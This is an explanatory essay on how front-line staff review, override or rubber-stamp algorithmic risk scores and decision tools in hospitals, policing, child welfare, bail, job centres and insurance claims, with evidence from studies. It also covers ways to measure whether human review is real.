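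Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call the nurses' response "repair work". A new tool disrupts some of the routines and relationships a workplace depends on, and someone has to repair them before the tool is useful. The nurses on Duke's rapid response team did most of this work. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they used their knowledge of the team's schedules and the doctors' moods to call when a doctor was likely to be receptive. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* adds that they sometimes covered several patients in one call so that doctors would not see them as a constant interruption. Sarro gathered information about a patient before she called, which gave her more to discuss than the score.

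These tactics involved medical judgement as well as politeness. A nurse who waits for a quiet moment delays the warning about a disease that needs early treatment. But if she calls at a bad moment, the doctor may dismiss the warning, which could delay treatment longer. The better choice depends on how ill the patient seems and how busy the doctor is, and the nurse has to decide without having examined the patient.

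Because of her preparation, the doctor heard relevant details from the patient's record along with the score. A score alone tells a doctor only that the model flagged the patient. Adding the details makes it closer to a colleague's opinion, and if the doctor agrees, it's hard to tell whether the score or the details were persuasive. The details probably made the calls more useful, but a plausible, false explanation could persuade a doctor to act on a bad score. Some staff did invent their own explanations for the scores and got them wrong, and the hospital later changed its training.

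Elish and Watkins found that this work is often hidden and undervalued, and HealthExec describes it as difficult, emotional and hard on the nurses. It will probably continue even after everyone is used to the tool. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, regard constant breakdown and repair as inherent to digital systems. Partly thanks to the nurses, Sepsis Watch was still in use when *Repairing Innovation* came out in 2020. Another hospital that bought the same model without giving its nurses time for such calls might get much worse results.

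### What the decision-maker doesn't see

Both groups of intermediaries received outputs they couldn't explain. The intelligence officers ended up replacing the model without their managers noticing, while the nurses made it usable. This difference probably comes partly from the people they reported to. The police managers wanted brief advice and didn't ask where it came from, so the officers could change the source without consequences. The doctors asked questions and could examine the patient themselves. Sepsis Watch also gave the nurses a particular patient to call about, whereas the police asked the intelligence officers to interpret and add to a long list, with few rules about what they could leave out.

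The doctors kept more control than the managers did, because they still made the diagnosis and could refuse to treat a patient for sepsis. But in both places, someone lower in the hierarchy had already made most of the judgements about what to do with the model's output. If a patient died after a nurse had held back a call, an inquiry that looked only at the score and the doctor's decision would miss the nurse's decision.

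Approval rates are misleading for the same reason. Managers who accept nearly every recommendation seem to trust the model, even if their staff have discarded most of its predictions. To detect this, an organisation has to record the model's output, what the intermediary passed on, and the final decision. The Dutch police could easily have checked by comparing the weekly map with the slide. At Duke, the times of each alert and call would show delays, but no log would record how a nurse had persuaded a sceptical doctor, and writing up every call would add to the nurses' work.

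Records would matter less if intermediaries felt free to say what they thought of a model. The intelligence officers complained about CAS, but only to each other and to the data scientists, who dismissed the complaints. If the officers had told the managers that they no longer used it, the police might have started asking what CAS was for well before 2025.

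## When do front-line staff overrule a model, and does it help?

The Dutch intelligence officers stopped using a model without telling the managers who relied on their advice. People who make the decisions themselves can simply decide against the model. Researchers have seen judges, police officers, radiologists and child welfare workers do this, so organisations that promise human judgement often provide it. But they usually also promise that people will correct the model's mistakes, and an override does that only when the model is wrong and the person is right.

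Staff also overrule models that may well be right. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores families reported to the child welfare office. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a caseworker who wanted to close a report with a score of 20, the highest possible, because the child was already locked up and investigating the family would have been no use. The model predicts whether a child will go into foster care, and the score may have correctly reflected this family's history, but the caseworker had to decide whether an investigation would help.

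An override is a correction when staff think the model's prediction is wrong, and a use of discretion when they think the decision should also depend on something other than what the model predicts. Later events can, in principle, show whether a correction was right, but they can't settle whether staff used discretion well, because that depends on what the organisation is trying to achieve.

### Ignoring the score

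Brayne and Christin, in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, combine fieldwork in a large urban police department with Christin's ethnography of a midsized criminal court. In both places, supporters of predictive algorithms described them as more objective and efficient than human discretion. But the people who were supposed to use the tools feared that they would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some used the tools as little as they could, and some obscured the data that the tools depended on.

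Neither fear depends much on whether a particular prediction is right. An officer who ignores a crime map because he dislikes being tracked will ignore its good predictions along with its bad ones. Brayne and Christin conclude that discretion remained, but the algorithms moved it to less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account.

Judges can also ignore a tool because they don't find it useful. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new tool that assesses a convicted person's risk of reoffending. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless. Pruss doesn't think distrust of algorithms explains this. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool until it mainly suggested when a judge should get more information about a defendant.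 In counties where judges routinely ordered a full background report anyway, that advice was redundant. The commission had also done a poor job of telling judges about the tool.

These judges sentenced people as they would have without the tool, so they were not overruling it. Any errors it made did no harm because it had no effect, but a good tool ignored in this way can't help defendants either, and the state still has to pay for it.

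Interviews are better at showing what judges think of a tool than whether it influences them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed how much judges risked by making certain decisions. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect criticism, and being able to point to official advice probably helps. If so, judges may follow a recommendation they don't find informative, just as the police officers avoided predictions that might have been useful.

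### Questioning the tool

Radiologists can examine the same image an AI tool analyses and form their own view of it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a major American hospital, where radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

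Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently used the AI's results, although all three departments nominally combined human and artificial intelligence. When the tool's result differed from their own judgment, they tried to work out how it related to what they knew, a practice Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation". The difference prompted them to reconsider their judgment, which they could then change or keep. The other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results had no real influence on their final decisions.

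The lung radiologists' practice takes time that a hospital may not want to give if it bought AI to get through more scans. The study also shows how radiologists reached their judgements, not whether they were right, so it doesn't prove that the lung patients got better diagnoses. But a doctor who investigates a disagreement at least has a chance of finding out whether they or the tool is wrong, unlike one who always or never sides with the tool.

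The tools have improved since then, and Knowable Magazine reports that some radiology systems now match or exceed doctors' performance. As a tool gets better, doctors will be wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises a 2025 editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argue that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". They want hospitals to give doctors and AI clearly separate roles instead of having both work on the same judgement. That would avoid many bad overrides, but it would also remove the second look that the lung radiologists found useful.

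### Catching wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child welfare offers better evidence on whether overrides help, because researchers have repeatedly studied one tool, used in Allegheny County. When someone reports suspected neglect to the county, a caseworker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. State law requires an investigation when the allegation meets its definition of abuse, so staff mainly have a choice about reports of neglect.

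Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as earlier reports about the family and time in jail. In the first version, one model predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate, and another predicted whether the child would go into foster care if it did. Staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the family. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could still decide against it.

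The tool is still in use, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, but the county has updated the model several times. The county describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the current model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home. A court can't act on harm that nobody discovers, and it sometimes removes children for reasons other than harm, so the score could mislead staff who read it as a measure of harm.

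For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault made some of the model's scores wrong. Database queries, for example, returned zeros for families that did have a record. Researchers could not ethically have shown child protection staff false scores on purpose, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the accident to study them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, they calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff saw.

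The tool clearly changed which referrals staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it was introduced, but the share they investigated among those that deserved the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also resisted many wrong scores. They investigated 66% of all referrals the tool labelled mandatory, compared with 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Families that should have been labelled mandatory were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct.

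These results are impressive, given that the staff did not know anything was wrong. But they don't measure exactly how often staff caught errors, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. A family with a true score of 17 may well need an investigation even if the tool wrongly gives it an 18. The correct score is also only what the model would have predicted with the right data, so a decision that agrees with it wasn't necessarily a good one.

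The results of the investigations are more persuasive. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. Investigators never see the score, so they could not have been copying the tool.

Staff probably managed this without suspecting that the tool was faulty. They could still read the correct records that the model was supposed to use, and they had heard the allegation, which was not an input to the model. A caseworker who reads that a child has been in foster care twice will worry about that child whatever the score is. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and they leave open whether people who start the job with the tool would do as well.

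The workers do not seem to have noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped reading the files. The workers therefore protected individual families from the tool's errors, but the fault remained. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, they were good real-time overseers, but the county still needed a systemic overseer.

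### Did the overrides reduce racial disparities?

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff decided between 2016 and 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, assuming that it would have investigated every referral that scored 15 or more. The tool would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff decided, the gap was 9 points.

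The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong dataset and sent them another. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the new dataset. The first three rows below are its corrected results, and the last follows from its count of mandatory labels.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
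|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 and above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory labels only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding held, but the comparison is less fair than it looks because the tool, with a cut-off of 15, would have selected about 59% of these children for investigation, while staff selected about 47%. A stricter cut-off would narrow the gap but probably not close it, since the gap is still 11.7 points when the tool selects only the mandatory cases, which are far fewer than staff selected.

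The first two rows show almost the same gap before and after the tool arrived, so staff may have achieved the smaller gap mostly by carrying on as before. The county had also never planned to let the tool decide alone. And a smaller gap isn't always better for children. If reported Black children are in more danger on average, perhaps because their families are poorer, some difference in investigation rates is justified.

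*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) makes the more practical comparison, between staff with and without the tool, using almost 80,000 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by about 3 points overall, and by 6 points among the referrals with the highest scores, where the county restricted discretion the most by requiring staff to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise.

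The decisions also seem to have become more accurate. After the tool arrived, staff less often turned away a referral only for a child in the family to enter foster care within six months. This kind of error fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Staff also carried out fewer investigations that led to nothing. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so they have a stake in these results. The reduction in the racial gap faded over time overall, but it lasted among the highest-scoring referrals.

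The studies may disagree about how much the gap changed because they cover different years and one counts children while the other counts referrals. Their main conclusions are compatible. The tool alone would have produced a larger gap than staff did, and staff produced a larger gap without the tool than with it. In the multi-year experiment in *Better Together*, access to the score also reduced racial disparities, mainly among children with low scores, perhaps because it led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children.

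Human overrides can widen racial disparities rather than reduce them. In earlier work on bail in Kentucky, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more. The racial gap in detention grew after the tool arrived, partly because of these overrides.

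### Disagreeing about what matters

Cheng and colleagues originally reported that the tool alone would have been more accurate than staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think that nobody can tell from the data which was more accurate. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But the county's own decisions affect both outcomes. For example, a child is less likely to enter foster care if nobody investigates, regardless of conditions at home.

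A more basic problem with the comparison is that staff were not trying to predict either outcome. The researchers spent time with nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. They wanted to know whether there was food in the fridge, whether the child was often alone and whether a parent was on drugs. The workers saw little value in predicting another report, since separated parents sometimes report each other out of spite. They also did not find foster care very relevant, because a child can enter it after an argument with a parent, without any abuse.

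Staff in Allegheny were therefore often using their discretion when they appeared to be correcting the tool's errors. In one case, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the caseworker intended to recommend one because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before. The tool's prediction that the daughter was very unlikely to enter foster care may have been correct, but she could still have needed her medicine.

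Some overrides rested on beliefs about the tool's accuracy that were not always sound. Nine of the thirteen workers thought it scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and one said that being on welfare raised a family's score. According to the county, receiving benefits went with a lower score for 45% of families, so a caseworker who takes a few points off for every family on benefits could be correcting an error that isn't there. But one supervisor defended the general suspicion, noting that poorer families might score higher because of other records, such as those of public mental health services.

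In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues studied how the same county's workers decided when to rely on the score. The workers drew on case details that the model lacked and on their beliefs about what the tool could do better or worse than they could. They also knew that the tool predicted something other than what they had to decide. Organisational pressures and incentives also affected their decisions, and these can make a worker agree with the tool more often without making either of them more accurate.

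Staff can also use a tool's limitations as an excuse. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports. The meetings took place before the pandemic, soon after the county introduced its own risk tool, which it has since updated. A random subset of the teams had access to the tool's score. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report first, then look at the score and take it into account.

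When the score matched their own judgement, the teams moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score. The teams dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative. When a score clearly conflicted with their judgement, they usually looked for reasons why the tool was wrong. One caseworker guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the score was 15 and replied, "I'm gonna stick with 8." The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both cases the team decided to do more about the report.

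Some of the teams' reasons were good. The model did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a family was already getting help. Other reasons were wrong, as when staff sometimes attributed high scores to a parent's criminal record, which this model did not use. The objection that the tool lacks context applies to every case, so a team that accepts it as a reason to ignore any score it dislikes will learn nothing from the scores.

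Like the lung radiologists, the Douglas County teams formed their own view before they considered the tool's. This should protect people from copying the machine, but it evidently isn't enough to make them use it well. Part of the reason may be that a caseworker who sees a surprising score of 15 can't find out what it is based on, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan again.

### Are overrides more accurate?

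Bail offers a cleaner test because judges and algorithms predict roughly the same thing. Judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial based mostly on how likely that person is to miss court or commit a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations in one American city.

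Nobody knows how a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved if the judge had released them, and counting the misconduct that follows each judge's decisions would favour judges who release hardly anyone. The researchers therefore compared judges who hear similar cases. If one judge releases many more people than another, the conduct of the additional people released gives some evidence about those the stricter judge would have detained.

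"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it.

An invented example shows why random overrides do damage. Suppose that 10% of the defendants an algorithm rates as low-risk would misbehave if released, and 40% of those it rates as high-risk. A judge overrules the algorithm by detaining 100 low-risk defendants and releasing 100 high-risk ones. If she picks them at random, she prevents 10 cases of misconduct and allows 40, which is 30 more than if she had followed the algorithm. To break even, she would have to find 100 defendants rated low-risk who are as likely to misbehave as the 100 high-risk defendants she releases. She can do that only if she has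 important information that the algorithm doesn't use.

Angelova and colleagues have suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. Judges may also have aims that the study's measure of accuracy leaves out, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. Such aims could justify some overrides that look like mistakes, but they are a less convincing defence of most judges' overrides unless judges pursued them much more often than anyone has shown.

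*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct barely changed. This suggests that public scrutiny can reduce overrides without making decisions noticeably better.

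Laboratory experiments largely support the bail study's discouraging result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better than they were, but the combination beat both when the people were better.

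People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when to trust the AI. The experiments used older systems, and newer ones will outperform people at more tasks, so human corrections will do harm more often unless the reviewer has information that the system lacks. This doesn't apply to discretion, because a caseworker can't use even a more accurate prediction of foster care to determine whether a child needs medicine today.

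### What a person can add

The evidence is more consistent than it first appears, because extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome and the person doesn't exaggerate its importance. Staff in Allegheny coped well with wrong scores because they had heard the allegation and could read correct records. Most bail judges presumably had extra information too, since they could see the defendant in court, but much of what they saw may not have been relevant.

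How well people catch a model's errors also depends on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people can reliably see when a computer has mistaken a dog for a cat, but are much less reliable at judging which children are at risk or which defendants will come to court. Unlike identifying an animal, these judgments are about the future, so even a perfect reviewer would often be wrong.

Staff may add most by concentrating on what the model leaves out rather than checking its arithmetic. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that in the *Better Together* experiment, workers with access to the score made decisions that led to fewer children in hospital with injuries. The results suggested that having the score let them concentrate on other important parts of the allegation. Injuries are a better test than agreement with the model or later foster care, because they are much closer to what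 child protection is supposed to prevent.

Front-line staff also need to learn from their mistakes, but many can't. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's call screeners did not find out what happened to families after their recommendations, whether or not the county investigated. A screener could therefore override the tool for ten years and become more confident without becoming more accurate. In other jobs the feedback is lopsided. A judge is likely to hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but never learns that a defendant kept in jail would have behaved well. People who get this kind of feedback learn to be cautious, whether or not caution is justified.

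An organisation could give its staff better feedback by asking them to record why they overrode a model and later showing them what happened. Allegheny already requires supervisors to document their reasons for deciding against a mandatory investigation. Such reasons would also help the people who maintain the model. "The score ignores two earlier reports" describes an error that a technician can check, and a few such notes might have exposed the faulty database queries within weeks. A complaint like "These parents keep reporting each other" concerns what the model predicts, so fixing the data won't resolve it, and someone has to decide whether the county is predicting the right thing. In 2018 the tool's designers stopped predicting repeat reports after noticing problems with that target themselves.

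## How can a real review be told from a rubber stamp?

Allegheny County's staff disagreed with their tool often enough for researchers to study the disagreements. In other organisations, people almost never depart from a system's recommendations, but that alone doesn't show whether they check them.

Polish job centres, the Spanish police and an American health insurer provide well-documented examples. Their systems used fixed rules or weights, not machine learning, but the people who reviewed the output had the same job as those who review a model's output.

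### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's labour ministry gave job centres a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It scored the answers to 24 questions, eight filled in from the job centre's records and 16 entered by a counsellor during an interview. It put about a third of people in the third profile, which cut them off from most help. Counsellors could change a profile, but they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change.

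Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the early figure at just under 1 in 100. A later count was higher but still below 4%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how and had been willing to.

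Counsellors could also influence the result without overriding it. They had to fit what people told them into fixed lists of answers. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers would object to the person having no address. If the problem was hygiene, she ticked a lack of job-seeking skills. Some counsellors made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. When they did this through their choice of answers, the log showed them agreeing with the software, although they had partly produced its result.

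The interviews were not necessarily thorough. In December 2014 they lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions at all. Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment, a difference that a national override rate doesn't show.

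Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights group that had studied statistics from 100 job centres, recommended letting people appeal against their profile. In 2018 Poland's constitutional court unanimously struck down a provision on profiling because the government, not parliament, had decided which data the tool could use. The ruling did not depend on whether counsellors really checked the profiles. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that profiling had become a routine exercise by the time Poland abolished it in June 2019.

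### The Spanish police

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers fill in a questionnaire, and a system called VioGén rates her risk of another attack. The rating determines how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers could raise the rating by hand but, according to a 2014 study, kept it in 95% of cases.

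Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) also takes the 95% figure from 2014 research, but describes it in one place as the share of cases in which the rating stays the same and in another as the share of officers who choose not to change it. The Polish figures show how far these two measures can differ, since half of the counsellors had changed a profile but they changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. The 95% probably refers to cases, since AlgorithmWatch also reports it that way.

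Eticas concludes that officers were deferring to the system. That is possible, but changing 5% of ratings isn't negligible. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) counts more than 7.1 million risk assessments since 2007. If the rate had held throughout, officers would have changed about 350,000 of them. That total doesn't show whether they changed the right ones. Similarly, for RisCanvi, which rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend, even an exact count of the ratings that prison staff change wouldn't show whether they changed the right ones.

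The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

The 95% figure is too old to describe what officers do now, because the system has changed a lot since the 2014 study. Spain introduced VioGén-2 in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), and a new police protocol followed in mid-2025. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model has no "no risk found" level. The official statistics for May, *Datos estadísticos* (2026), list four levels from low to extreme, each with compulsory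 protection measures.

In March 2026 the regional government of Madrid asked for a review of how VioGén-2 rates risk. Three of the last four women killed in the region had low ratings, according to the Comunidad de Madrid (2026). That is a good reason to examine those cases, but it doesn't show that the ratings are generally wrong. If 90,000 women had a low rating and three of them were killed, while 10,000 had a higher rating and one of them was killed, the women with higher ratings would have faced three times the risk even though three of the four victims had low ratings.

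### Cigna's doctors

Cigna, a large American health insurer, built a system called PxDx that compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim doesn't match, a company doctor signs the refusal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found from internal records that doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

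That adds up to about 100 hours of work. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that denying 50 claims took 10 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Patients can still face an unexpected bill, though. The system may well speed up payments when the codes match, but Cigna didn't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, said no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

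Muney defended the system by saying that it identifies claims Cigna already has a right to refuse, and that checking each one by hand would require many more doctors. On this view, Cigna made the medical judgement when it wrote the list. That would be reasonable if the list were right for every patient, but a general rule can be wrong for a particular person, which is why state rules often require a doctor to review the individual claim.

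The evidence that Cigna's doctors were rubber-stamping comes from the time they took. Outsiders can't calculate how often the doctors overrode the system, because ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved and how many it sent to doctors for refusal.

Two Cigna members have since sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures.

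### Why a low override rate proves little

An override rate mixes good overrides with bad ones. Suppose that a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches a share *s* of those errors, which is the catch rate, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. Then:

override rate = *e·s* + (1 − *e*)*·f*

The reviewer fixes an error in *e·s* of all cases and makes a correct output wrong in (1 − *e*)*·f* of them. Very different reviewers can have the same total of these two shares. In this invented example, three people each review the same 10,000 cases, and the system is wrong in 300 of them.

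| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 270 | 0 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 540 | 270 |

Ana and Ben both approve 97% of the outputs, but Ana catches every error and Ben catches one in ten. Without a reviewer, 300 decisions would have been wrong. Ben corrects 30 of them but overturns more than 30 correct outputs, so he makes the results worse. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Ben fails that test even though he is active and willing to disagree with the system.

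Cleo looks most like a rubber stamp, since she approves 99.7% of the outputs. She is a poor reviewer, but she leaves half as many wrong decisions as Ben. A manager who set a minimum override rate to discourage rubber-stamping would be pleased with Ben and might push Cleo to copy him.

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e·s* is larger than (1 − *e*)*·f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. If the system is wrong in 3% of cases and she catches half of its errors, she adds more errors than she removes when she overrides more than about 1.5% of the correct outputs. This limit falls as the system improves. At a 1% error rate, it is about 0.5% if she still catches half of the errors.

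This calculation treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a Spanish officer raises a woman's rating unnecessarily, the police spend time they could have used elsewhere, but if he leaves a dangerous rating too low, she may die. Officers could therefore be right to raise many ratings that later turn out to have been high enough.

When the error rate is known, the override rate shows the largest share of errors that reviewers could have corrected, because each correction requires an override. If the Polish tool had put 5% of people in the wrong profile, counsellors who changed 0.58% of profiles could have corrected at most about 12% of its mistakes. But the ministry had no independent record of which profile was right for each person. It had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile, a target based partly on what was practical and affordable.

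### Planting errors

Organisations have several other ways to tell whether people are checking, each with its own blind spots.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The catch rate for known mistakes | Real mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Time per case | Reviews too short to be real | Slow reviews that check nothing |
| Judgement recorded before seeing the output | How much the output sways people | Whether it sways them the right way |
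| Blind second review | Mistakes in both approvals and overrides | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Reversals on appeal | Wrong refusals that people fought | Wrong approvals, and refusals nobody fought |

To seed an error, an organisation takes a case with a well-established answer, gives it a wrong output and places it among the real cases in a reviewer's normal queue. This is the most direct way to measure a catch rate, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. If the reviewer approves the wrong output, somebody else has to stop the decision before it takes effect. The organisation also has to include cases where the output is known to be right, or it will mistake reviewers who reject outputs indiscriminately for careful ones.

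The mammography experiment described by the EDPS worked in much the same way, and the wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists as well as junior ones. A hospital that relies on senior doctors to catch an AI tool's mistakes should therefore test those doctors too, in its own clinic.

Small tests give imprecise answers. If a reviewer catches 21 of 30 seeded errors, the best estimate of her catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Estimating it to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 320 seeded errors. If she reviews 50 cases a day and 1% of them are seeded, she will need about 640 working days to see that many. A team of 20 would see them in under seven weeks, so the method is much better for measuring a team than one person.

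The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants, and how many. Allegheny's faulty scores tested its staff by accident, and staff resisted many of them partly because the records they could see were correct. They might have done worse if the records had contained the same mistake as the score. Planting only absurd errors will inflate the catch rate, and planting too many errors will make reviewers unusually suspicious. The best errors to plant are probably the system's own past mistakes, particularly those that a reviewer once approved.

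Planting errors in live cases is sometimes too dangerous. Child protection offices can use closed cases instead, although staff who know it is an exercise may check more carefully than usual. Planting errors is better suited to testing people who approve AI agents' commands, because a harmful command can be planted where it can't run.

Organisations could run such tests before they start using a system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A seeded test on the agency's own staff would be much stronger evidence than a promise that a human makes the final decision.

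### Timing reviewers

Review time is easy to measure because most software already records when someone opens and closes a case. A very short time can rule out a real review, since nobody can open a medical file, read it and compare it with a policy in 1.2 seconds.

A long review time proves much less than a short one. A reviewer might leave a case open while away from her desk, or spend ten minutes looking for reasons to agree with the system. Averages can also mislead. If someone approves 95 cases in 2 seconds each and spends 10 minutes on each of 5 others, the average is about 32 seconds, which is far from the time spent on any of them. That pattern could be negligent, or sensible if the reviewer has a reliable way to tell which 5 cases need attention. To find out, the organisation would have to check the 95 for errors.

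Managers can also set the review time in advance. An article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment beforehand. Medical directors complained that this was too little time to do these cases well. Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, but may still be too short. To learn how long a proper review takes, an organisation should time a few careful ones before it sets a target.

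### Recording a judgement first

An organisation can also make reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's output. If they then change it, the organisation can see how much the output influenced them. Without that record, a reviewer who agreed from the start looks the same as one who deferred to the system.

Suppose a reviewer's first judgement differs from the system's in 100 cases, and she switches to the system's answer in 80 of them. She is relying heavily on the system, which helps if it was right in 70 of those 80 cases and hurts if it was right in only 20. The organisation needs to know the right answers before it can say whether she should trust the system less.

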